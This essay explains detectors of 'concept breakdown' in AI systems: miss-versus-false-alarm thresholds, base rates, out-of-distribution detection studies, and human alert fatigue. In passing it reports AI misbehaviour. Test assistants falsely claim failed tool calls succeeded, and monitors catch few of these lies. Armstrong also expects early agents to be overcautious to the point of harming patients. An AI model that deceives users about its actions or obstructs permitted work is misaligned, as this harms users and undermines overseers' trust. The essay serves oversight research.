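# False alarms in detectors of concept breakdown: alert fatigue, paralysis and where to set the threshold

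## Concept-breakdown detectors and their two kinds of error

A concept-breakdown detector monitors an AI system at work and flags situations where one of the system's value concepts, such as "harm" or "what the patient wants", no longer clearly applies. AI systems learn such concepts from examples that cover a limited range of situations. Outside that range, a concept may split into several readings that lead to different actions. A system that carries on with whichever reading it happened to learn can then do damage with no outward sign that anything is wrong. When the detector raises a flag, the system pauses, asks a person or proceeds more cautiously.

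A concept-breakdown detector can miss a real breakdown, or it can raise a false alarm when the concept applies well. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The risk of a catastrophic miss is a reason to make the detector very sensitive, but the choice also depends on how frequent false alarms affect the people who respond to them and the agent that has to stop for them.

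### How a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the underlying problem "model splintering". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he describes it as what happens when the features or concepts that a system's goals rely on break down.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, traces the problem to the way ordinary concepts work. Outside mathematics, a word like "death" names a bundle of features that usually occur together. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain once went together so reliably that doctors could define death by the heart alone. Then they learned to restart hearts. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons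 for killing their patients.

As an example, Armstrong borrows two kinds of object from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. Suppose a sorting machine earns reward for each rube it finds, and every red object in its training data is also a smooth cube that doesn't glow. "Count the red things" fits that data, but so do "count the cubes" and any mix of the four features whose weights add up to one. The choice between these rules makes no difference as long as the features always occur together. If the machine then meets a red cube with fur, counting red things and counting smooth things give different totals, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either rule.

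Armstrong's formal version treats a model as a set of features, a set of environments where the model is valid, and a probability distribution that links the features. A reward splinters in the move to a richer model when at least two natural extensions of it match the old reward where the old model was valid but clearly differ from each other elsewhere. Without the restriction to natural extensions, every novelty would count as splintering, because someone can always invent an extension that treats one particular object differently for no reason. A new feature does not always splinter a reward. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple, the natural extensions still classify the same objects as rubes.

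This failure already occurs in practice. Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, which are used to treat them. In patients who had not yet been treated, the classifier's label was therefore not a reliable sign of a collapsed lung.

Values can break down in the same way. People in honour cultures would mostly have thought of honour as a single, well-defined thing. It has since split into reputation, chastity, a code of conduct, a right to precedence, vengeance and personal integrity, among others. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. The AI would have had to choose among these meanings, and Homer would have had little reason to suspect that it faced a choice.

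### Ten thousand care requests

A hypothetical agent settles 10,000 care requests a day for a large health system. It grants, refuses or amends each request according to a concept it has learned, "what the patient wants". The concept works for nearly all of them because what the patient asks for today matches what they wrote down years ago, or differs for an ordinary reason that a phone call would clear up. It breaks down in the other 10 requests.

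The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a case of this kind. A woman who identifies deeply with her intellect signs an advance directive (instructions to her doctors in case she loses the capacity to decide) that refuses life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect. She enjoys gardening and music, and her present interests seem to favour going on living. Suppose she then catches pneumonia and wants the antibiotics that her directive refused.

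More facts about the patient would not settle the request. The law usually ranks the directive first. Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier wishes should take priority because a patient who has lost the capacity for autonomy can no longer override them. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a patient who still values things, such as family ties, keeps the authority to have those values guide her care. An agent that learned "what the patient wants" from people with intact minds has learned nothing that decides between these two views.

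### From a situation to a flag

A detector takes a situation and a learned concept, and scores how likely it is that the concept has broken down in that situation. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it.

A detector can score a case by measuring how far it lies from the examples behind the concept. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment theory, gives a toy example. Someone answers yes to the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Both "odd numbers" and the much narrower "primes between 3 and 19" fit these answers. A system that uses the narrow reading will treat 9, or a huge odd number, as outside what its user has approved. The article suggests that an AI planner could flag the steps of a plan that fall outside the narrow concept and refer them to the user.

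Armstrong has proposed a score that measures disagreement instead. Collect the candidate readings r that fit the training data, and give each a weight f(r), which is larger the closer the fit and the simpler the reading. Let m(r) be the most value the agent could expect, judged by r, if it pursued r alone. The score is

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

The left-hand term is the total achievable if the best action could be chosen separately for each reading. The right-hand term is the most that a single course of action can achieve across all of them. The gap is zero when one course of action is best on every reading.

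Armstrong applies the measure to an agent's whole policy, but it is easier to follow on one request. In the case of the woman with pneumonia, suppose "follow the directive" and "follow her present wishes" each have a weight of one half. Treating her is worth 0 by the directive and 1 by her present wishes, and withholding treatment reverses these values. Each reading could reach 1 on its own, so the left-hand term is 1. Either action is worth only 0.5 under the mix, so the score is 0.5. If a patient wants a flu vaccination and her directive also asks for it, vaccinating her is worth 1 on both readings and the score is 0.

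Once a flag goes up, something has to happen next. Armstrong's work proposes or implies three responses: ask a human, act conservatively, or stop.

Asking a human makes sense at a breakdown because human feedback is slow and expensive, and that is where it is most useful. Armstrong is lukewarm about asking as a long-term approach, and on AXRP called it "more of a practical stopgap for current systems". Armstrong also distinguishes cases where people have a clear preference they never spelled out, which one answer from a reviewer can settle, from cases where people have no settled view, as with the dementia patient. In the latter, the reviewer is making a decision that nobody has made before.

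Acting conservatively means choosing something tolerable on every reading, with more caution the more the concept has splintered. Armstrong's rough method is to add up the logarithms of the values that the readings assign to each option. Suppose treating the woman at home with tablets, and never admitting her to hospital, is worth 0.4 on both readings. A plain average would still favour one of the extreme options, at 0.5 against 0.4. Adding logarithms favours the compromise, because the extreme option has a value near zero on one reading, and the logarithm of such a value is a very large negative number. But Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that when two readings are directly opposed, no option is good on both, and Armstrong accepted that the method does not really work for strictly antagonistic values.

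Armstrong says less about the remaining option, stopping the agent, and is more interested in agents that can handle a breakdown themselves without anyone switching them off. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, a follow-up to Armstrong's work, suggests pausing an AI automatically when it has a major confusion about something safety-critical, such as corrections from its supervisor, and making "do nothing" the default when every option looks bad. For the care agent, doing nothing means that the request waits, and delay can harm a patient with pneumonia.

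### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The detector makes a miss if it gives the pneumonia request a low score and raises no flag, so that the agent treats the woman or lets her die according to whichever reading it learned. Now suppose a man with early dementia asks for a hearing aid, and the detector flags his request because his file mentions both dementia and a directive. This is a false alarm, because the directive covers only resuscitation and the concept still applies.

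The miss rate is the share of real breakdowns that the detector fails to flag, so missing 2 of the day's 10 breakdowns gives a miss rate of 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags, so 999 false alarms among the 9,990 sound requests give a rate of 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real breakdowns, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flags that are false, which is far higher when breakdowns are this rare.

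No threshold gets rid of both errors, because sound cases can look strange and breakdowns can look ordinary. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that rate airline passengers for danger. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so someone has to fix a threshold and accept a trade-off. For the care agent the picture might look like this, with s for sound requests and b for breakdowns:

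```
                threshold
             sssss  |  bbbbb
           sssssssss|bbbbbbbbb
          ssssssssss|bbbbbbbbbb
        ssssssssssMM|FFbbbbbbbbbb
     ssssssssssMMMMM|FFFFFbbbbbbbbbb
     20   30   40   50   60   70   80
                  score
```

M and F mark the region where the two groups overlap. Breakdowns in the M region score below the threshold and are missed, while sound requests in the F region score above it and cause false alarms. Moving the threshold to the left shrinks the M region and enlarges the F region. The sketch shows the groups at equal size, but sound requests outnumber breakdowns by 999 to 1.

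This example assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 40 for sound requests and 60 for breakdowns. The last column gives the miss rate of a better detector, which scores breakdowns around 70 and sound requests as before.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Miss rate, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7% | 31% | 3,082 | 0.6% |
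| 50 | 16% | 16% | 1,585 | 2% |
| 55 | 31% | 7% | 667 | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 2% | 227 | 16% |

Moving the threshold from 55 down to 45 cuts the miss rate from 31% to 7% and raises the day's false alarms from 667 to more than 3,000. The bell curves are only a convenience, since with distributions of any shape, raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them. Each flag removed or added is either a false alarm or a catch.

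The better detector makes fewer errors of both kinds. With its threshold at 55, it misses 7% of breakdowns and flags 7% of sound requests, where the original detector, set at 50, had 16% of each. A detector improves when it uses information that better distinguishes breakdowns from sound requests. If it checked whether a directive covers the treatment in question, it would no longer flag the man with the hearing aid but would still flag the woman with pneumonia. For yes-or-no diagnosis in general, Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, distinguish methods that make the diagnosis more accurate from methods that balance the true cases found against the false alarms.

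A single false alarm does little harm compared with a miss. The hearing-aid request takes a minute of a reviewer's time, and the man gets his answer a little late. The harm comes from volume, because after hundreds of flags that needed no action, reviewers may stop looking and approve whatever arrives. A flag on the woman with pneumonia would then protect her no better than a miss. Arbital proposes referring unusual steps to the user but acknowledges that this inherits the standard problems with user checking.

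False alarms can also stop an agent from working. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* notes that if the threshold is too low, the AI can no longer do anything, and if it is too high, the detector misses things that matter. An overcautious agent can also do harm without coming to a standstill. In the research outline *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong expects the first agents built to avoid side effects to be far too conservative. He gives the example of a super-surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

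## Why most flags are false

The care agent's detector flagged the man who wanted a hearing aid because his file looked unusual, although the concept "what the patient wants" applied to him without difficulty. Such false alarms are common because detectors respond to novelty, and concepts still apply to most novel cases. Filtering out harmless novelty would help, but most flags would still be false. Breakdowns are so rare that even a small error rate on the thousands of sound cases produces more false flags than there are real breakdowns.

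### One more rube

Armstrong encountered the problem of harmless novelty while defining splintering, so his definition counts only natural extensions of the old reward. Under a simpler definition, a reward would have splintered whenever any two of its extensions disagreed.

In a hypothetical factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, a machine earns reward for every red object. One more object arrives, an ordinary rube full of palladium like the others. Under the simpler definition the reward has splintered, because the rule "count the red things, except that one" fits all the old data but disagrees with "count the red things" about the new object. Armstrong points out that the same kind of rule can be written for an exact copy of the training set, or for the same training set kept for a few seconds longer. A detector that used this definition would therefore flag every case it received.

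Philosophers know this trick from Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour that covers green things examined before some date and blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. In a companion note, *technical model refinement formalism*, Armstrong loosely defines a natural extension as one that meets some standard of naturalness or simplicity. If the old reward was an object's momentum, and momentum still makes sense in the richer model, then momentum is the natural extension and nothing has splintered. The rule with an exception for one rube fails this standard because the exception adds length for no reason.

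Simplicity depends on the vocabulary, though. Armstrong remarks that it makes a big difference whether a model's new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". A rule that treats feverish patients differently is simpler to write with the second feature. He also suggests measuring the degree of splintering instead of giving a yes or no, so the operator has to choose a threshold.

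One reader of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that a rule with an exception is sometimes the right one. The factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, and a machine that follows the natural rule would try to sort them with the rest. So restricting the detector to natural extensions prevents an unlimited number of false alarms, but it also makes the detector occasionally miss a real breakdown.

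### The growing blockchain

On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised a similar difficulty with Armstrong, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. The blockchain is longer on almost any day than it has ever been. When the next block arrives, any concept could in principle carry on as before or flip into its opposite, and past data can't rule out the flip. Filan asked whether concepts were therefore splintering all the time. "Model splintering is constantly happening," Armstrong agreed. He said the number of possible ways to extend concepts is huge and always growing, but the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. An agent has to extend only the concepts that human values closely depend on, and hardly anyone cares about the length of the blockchain for its own sake.

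Filan thought this moved the problem elsewhere. An agent that looks after his bank balance still has to work out that he wants it to go up when the blockchain is one block longer, and he asked how a programmer would code that. Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate extension on criteria such as simplicity, not reversing without a reason, and fit with people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), then choosing the one with the best total. He also expected many of the odd extensions to cancel out, because for every one that reverses a value at the next block, another doubles it. Filan objected that an agent that averages "value happiness tomorrow" with "value the opposite tomorrow" ends up valuing nothing. Armstrong replied that scientists face the same problem whenever they predict the future from the past. They handle it with a prior preference for simple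 rules, and no human value we know of flips without a reason.

This is a reasonable defence of ignoring the blockchain, but it gives little help to someone building a detector. Filan contrasted the blockchain with a change that switches off everyone's consciousness. People can tell at once that this change matters and that the next block does not, but as Armstrong acknowledged, they use human judgement to do so. He expects some of that judgement to enter a system through its programmers' choices. For example, a programmer who tells a filter to treat list articles as likely clickbait builds in a view about what is good for readers. A detector without such judgement can only measure how new a situation is. Armstrong gives a repainted car as a case where the concept obviously still applies, but on that measure it differs from a genuine breakdown only in degree.

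### Detectors that react to style

Machine-learning researchers have built many detectors that measure newness, mostly for image classifiers. They call this out-of-distribution detection, where the "distribution" is the range of data that a system learned from. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two ways new data can differ from that range. In a semantic shift, a new category appears, such as a bicycle when the system has no category for bicycles. In a covariate shift, the categories stay the same but other features change, such as the lighting on a familiar street at night.

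A semantic shift matches concept breakdown more closely than a covariate shift does, because the system's categories no longer fit. Many covariate shifts resemble the hearing-aid request. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for these detectors, still counts a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog. Neither comparison is exact. A system may well perform worse at night, so a flag then can be useful even though every category still applies. Someone can supply the correct label for a photograph of a bicycle, but there is no agreed answer to the request of the woman with dementia and pneumonia.

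Most early tests of out-of-distribution detectors either left out harmless changes of style or counted them as things to flag. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted them as sound inputs. In one experiment they trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested whether detectors could pick out images of letters. They set each threshold so that 5% of sound images raised a false alarm. With only MNIST digits as the sound images, a well-regarded detector that scores the network's raw outputs missed 1.77% of the letters. When they added digits from postal mail and photographs of house numbers, which people still read as digits, and reset the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, the same detector missed 99.99% of the letters.

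The collapse happened because the detector scored most of the restyled digits as stranger than the letters, which look much like MNIST. To let nearly all the valid digit images through, the threshold had to rise so far that almost no letter scored above it. An operator who kept the old threshold would have caught the letters but also received many false flags on house numbers.

The same experiment shows that a detector can score well by measuring image style, without any information about what a digit is. A crude measure of style, computed from the averages and spreads in the network's first layer, missed only 0.78% of the letters in the original test. The team's method subtracts this style score from an overall score of unfamiliarity, and it missed 10.93% of the letters when the test included the restyled digits. On chest X-rays, where images from other hospitals counted as acceptable, it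 missed 8% of the CT scans and bone X-rays that it should have flagged. A standard detector that relies on the classifier's confidence missed 98%. But ignoring style makes a detector worse when style is a helpful clue. In the original digit test, the new method missed 53% of the images of textures, objects and scenes, while the older detector missed 0.4%.

The pattern holds on larger images as well as on toy problems like digits. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 photographs from 637 categories missing from the standard ImageNet training set. They picked the photographs by hand to resemble the training photographs in everything except their subject, then ran nine detectors on 13 networks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random image from a new category as stranger than a random image from a familiar one, so guessing scores 50%.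 When the familiar images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best detector scored about 81%. When they were sketches of familiar objects, all nine detectors scored between 26% and 46%, which means that more often than not they rated a sketch of something familiar as stranger than a photograph of something new.

Zooming in on a photograph can make a detector rate a familiar object as much less familiar. Three modern detectors first rated a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the photographs from new categories. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised an ostrich with 98% confidence, but two of the detectors rated the picture as more familiar than only about 61% of the new-category photographs. The researchers also tried networks with random weights, for which nothing can be familiar because they have learned from no data. The detectors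 still tended to flag blurred images and pass noisy ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that refining the usual detectors cannot solve the problem of false alarms. Some detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what the operator wants to know, and the two types fail in different ways. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, because it never needed to learn the features that set dogs apart.

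A classifier is unsure how to label a photograph containing two familiar objects, although nothing in it is new. When Li and colleagues tested whether detectors based on uncertainty could tell such photographs from images of new categories, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. They were also overconfident about new images, missing more than 60% of them on average across 14 networks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. Even in the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the features of new and familiar images overlapped so much that any detector using them would have an error of over 5%.

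The researchers think flagging is the wrong aim for many uses. A hospital would rather have a system that reads scans from another hospital's machine correctly than one that flags them all. The two aims can also conflict. When the researchers trained a network to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on harmlessly altered images fell by more than 10%. The care agent's designers face a similar choice with every change of form or phrasing. They can have the agent flag the change or teach the agent to handle it, which would send fewer cases to reviewers.

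### Harmless Swahili

Evidence from language models is newer and comes closer to flags on value concepts. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, classifiers that judge whether an AI assistant's conversation is safe. They kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. For instance, calls to outside software tools always succeeded in the training conversations and were always labelled "safe". In one test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model had learned something like "tool calls are safe", a reading of "safe" that no longer fits when a call fails.

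With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model alone caught 38.8% of the misbehaviour, averaged over the seven kinds. The researchers then added a measure of unfamiliarity, the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how those are spread. The combination caught 44.8%. The researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili to test the detectors on harmless novelty, and the combination flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none.

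Those false alarms are harder to accept because the detector also missed most of the real problems. On the test of missing or failed tools, it caught 2.7% of the deceptions, against 0.6% for the guard model alone, and it caught 1.8% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. A change of language is easy to detect and usually harmless, while a lie about a failed tool call may alter only a few words in an otherwise familiar-looking conversation.

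Feng and colleagues also reduced the false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the detector caught as much misbehaviour as before. This is good evidence that developers can quickly remove a known source of false alarms. But someone first has to check that the flagged conversations are harmless, and the repair covers only the kind of novelty in those examples. The next unfamiliar language or file format may require the same work again.

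One alternative is to measure disagreement, which in principle avoids the trouble with Swahili. Armstrong's score stays at zero when one course of action is best on every reading, however strange the case looks. This only works if the agent holds several readings that really differ. Feng and colleagues tested a rough version by training five guard models and using the highest of their five scores. Together the models caught 37.1% of the misbehaviour, slightly less than a single model, because their scores were highly correlated. Armstrong anticipated this difficulty on AXRP, where he said that getting the right extension among the candidates is harder than choosing it.

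### The arithmetic of rare breakdowns

Suppose now that someone solves most of the problem of harmless novelty, so that sound cases rarely score high. Let b be the base rate of breakdowns, h the hit rate (the share of breakdowns that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate) and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, b·N are breakdowns, and the detector flags b·h·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N cases are sound, and the detector flags (1 − b)·f·N of those. Precision is the share of all flags that are real breakdowns, so N cancels:

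precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

For the care agent, with 10 breakdowns among its 10,000 daily requests, b is 0.001. Give it a better detector than either of those in the earlier table. The scores of sound requests and breakdowns again follow bell curves of equal width, but the two averages now lie 3.29 standard deviations apart. By the AUROC measure this detector scores 99%, well above the 81% that the best detector reached on new categories in ImageNet. Three settings of its threshold give these results:

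| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Breakdowns caught a day | False alarms a day | Flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 509 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 17% | 9.9 | 1,680 | 1,690 | 0.6% |

Even at the strictest setting, nine flags in ten are false. At the most sensitive setting, about one flag in 170 marks a real breakdown.

Before any flag, the odds that a request is a breakdown are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by h/f, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At the strictest setting h/f is about 111, which brings the odds to roughly 1 to 9. At the middle setting it is 19, and at the most sensitive one it is about 6. Lowering the threshold therefore produces more flags but makes each one weaker evidence. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 95% adds about 285 false alarms for every extra breakdown caught, and raising it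 from 95% to 99% adds about 2,900.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common breakdowns are. At the middle setting, precision would be 95% if half of all requests were breakdowns, 68% if one in ten were, and 16% if one in a hundred were. A laboratory test with equal numbers of breakdowns and sound cases can therefore make a detector look excellent even though most of its flags would be false in use if breakdowns are rare.

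The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this argument about psychological tests in 1955. They showed that a test which separates two groups well can still cause more errors than it prevents when one of the groups is rare. If the operator switched off the care agent's detector, there would be 10 errors in the day, all misses. With the detector at its middle setting, there are about 500, nearly all false alarms. Switching it off would therefore mean fewer errors, but counting errors is a poor way to decide when a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

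*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) later applied the same reasoning to detecting break-ins from a computer system's records. In its example, a system produces a million records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its flags to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside the 20 real ones.

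Real detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far from such rates. If the care agent's detector had an AUROC of 80%, close to the best result in *ImageNet-OOD*, and its scores still followed bell curves, it would have to flag about two thirds of all sound requests to catch 95% of the breakdowns. It would raise about 6,750 flags a day, of which about one in 700 would mark a real breakdown.

Harmless novelty lowers precision by raising the false-alarm rate, f. If an operator runs the combined monitor of Feng and colleagues on 10,000 conversations, 10 of which contain the kinds of misbehaviour they tested, then at their 1% false-alarm threshold it catches between four and five of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 4.3%. If 100 of the safe conversations are in Swahili, the false alarms nearly double and precision drops to 2.2%. Compared with the guard model alone, the distance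 measure adds an average of 0.6 catches and about 98 false alarms. The 20 extra training examples would reduce those added false alarms to about 8, but the 99 on ordinary conversations would remain, so precision would still be only about 4%.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the base rate of concept breakdowns in a real deployment. An operator can't calculate it from the flags alone, since they exclude missed breakdowns and reviewers may disagree about which flags were correct. But the base rate would have to be many times higher than 0.1% for most flags at the middle setting to be real. Hospital alarms, which are also meant to detect rare events, are mostly false too. A flag at the middle setting is still informative, because it raises the chance of a breakdown from 0.1% to 1.9%, but a reviewer who dismissed all 509 flags without opening any of the requests would be right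 about 98% of them.

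## How repeated false alarms change what people do

In experiments with simulated alarms, some people develop much the same habit as a reviewer who dismisses all 509 of the care agent's daily flags and so approves whatever the agent proposed. Psychologists have identified several causes of this habit. Some depend mainly on precision, and others on how much work arrives at once or how long the reviewer has been working, so a remedy for one cause may not fix another. A rest break, for example, does not make the next flag more likely to be real.

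### The cry-wolf effect

After repeated false alarms, people respond to the next alarm more slowly or not at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1984 book about this cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured it in 138 students, who worked on a demanding hand-eye task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

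Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a student who responds to a random 25% of them makes the right call 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), while one who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. People seem to match by intuition. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found that, in choices with money at stake, many people who matched rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it to them.

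A reviewer who opened only 1.9% of the care agent's flags, to match their precision, would open about 10 of the 509 each day and approve the rest unread. If those 10 were chosen at random, the reviewer would see a real breakdown once every five or six days on average, although the detector flags nine or ten real breakdowns every day.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked at individual habits as well as averages. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they had five seconds to decide whether to send a container back. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and the students could not verify them. When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of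 21 students responded to nearly all of them. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

The change may be abrupt. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. All of these alarms were much more precise than the care agent's flags. Even the least precise, at 10%, were about five times as precise as its flags at the middle setting.

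Manzey and colleagues then let 80 new students check the container by opening a display, which took about eight seconds and always showed whether the container was faulty. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. The checks took time from the other task. Students in the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 19% fewer supply orders than similar groups in the first experiment.

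A longer check, of about 14 seconds, made little difference to a third set of students. But when students had a third task to do at the same time, those whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. So poor precision led people to give up on alarms that they could check only when it was combined with a heavy workload.

Some flags on value concepts can be checked this way. A glance at the directive is enough to clear the hearing-aid request, but no display can show the right answer for the woman with dementia and pneumonia. The chemical plant is therefore some evidence that people will keep clearing false alarms if the check is quick. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a real breakdown, because approval is then also a way to avoid a hard decision.

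### When the alarm is silent

An alarm system also affects what people do when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested separating two forms of trust. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should lower compliance because they make the alarm less believable, and misses should lower reliance because they make silence less reassuring.

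The care agent's reviewers have good reason to trust that an unflagged request is not a breakdown. At the middle setting, the detector leaves about 9,490 requests a day unflagged, and only about one in 19,000 of those is a breakdown. A reviewer who stopped trusting the detector and began to sample unflagged requests would read many of them and find almost no breakdowns.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms could cause that kind of distrust. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range on half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never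 sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

The false alarms lowered compliance, as expected. Students who got false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose alarm only missed failures. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm, whereas the group with the miss-prone alarm was not significantly worse. But the false alarms seemed to lower reliance too. Even when the alarm was silent and they had no reason to look at the gauge, students who got false alarms tracked the target worse than those with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses.

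That conclusion is less secure than the drop in compliance. Each group had about eight students, and the difference in tracking between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms while the miss-prone group heard eight, so the number of interruptions may account for part of the effect. The students in the chemical plant kept trusting silence no matter how many false alarms they had heard. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a cockpit alert with four false alarms for every miss improved performance, and argued that miss-prone alerts are the ones that harm it.

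More recent work on driving suggests that false alarms can also cancel the benefit of correct warnings. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), early warnings helped people find a hazard in a road scene about 400 milliseconds sooner, even though 20% of the warnings came at the wrong time. In the other experiment, where the errors included false alarms, equally reliable warnings did not help. Hazards were not equally common in the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

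These experiments measure how people divide their attention when they lose a few points or a small bonus for each error. None of them compares the harm of a missed catastrophe with the harm of an ignored alarm.

### Rare targets

A reviewer may read every flagged request and still miss a real breakdown. This is more likely when few flags are real breakdowns, because people overlook what they are searching for more often when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to this prevalence effect in 2005 with a task modelled on baggage screening. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

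In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things when targets were rare. But people became much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. That average may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, almost any plausible correction would leave a substantial shift.

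The reviewer is in effect a second detector with their own threshold. The prevalence of targets they face is the detector's precision, meaning the share of flags that are real breakdowns. If the operator lowers the detector's threshold to catch more breakdowns, precision falls, and the reviewer demands stronger evidence before calling anything a breakdown. The reviewer then dismisses some of the extra breakdowns the detector caught. Most of the low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, so the care agent's 1.9% is just below the best-studied range.

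Some breakdowns will be much rarer than average. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A care reviewer might see dozens of outdated directives before the first one that conflicts with what a patient now enjoys.

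The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts by Wolfe's group, which included pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on performance, worked, but they also led searchers to raise more false alarms. An easier medical search task in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* showed no sign of the effect, even in novices. However, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that expert mammogram readers are susceptible to it in clinical work.

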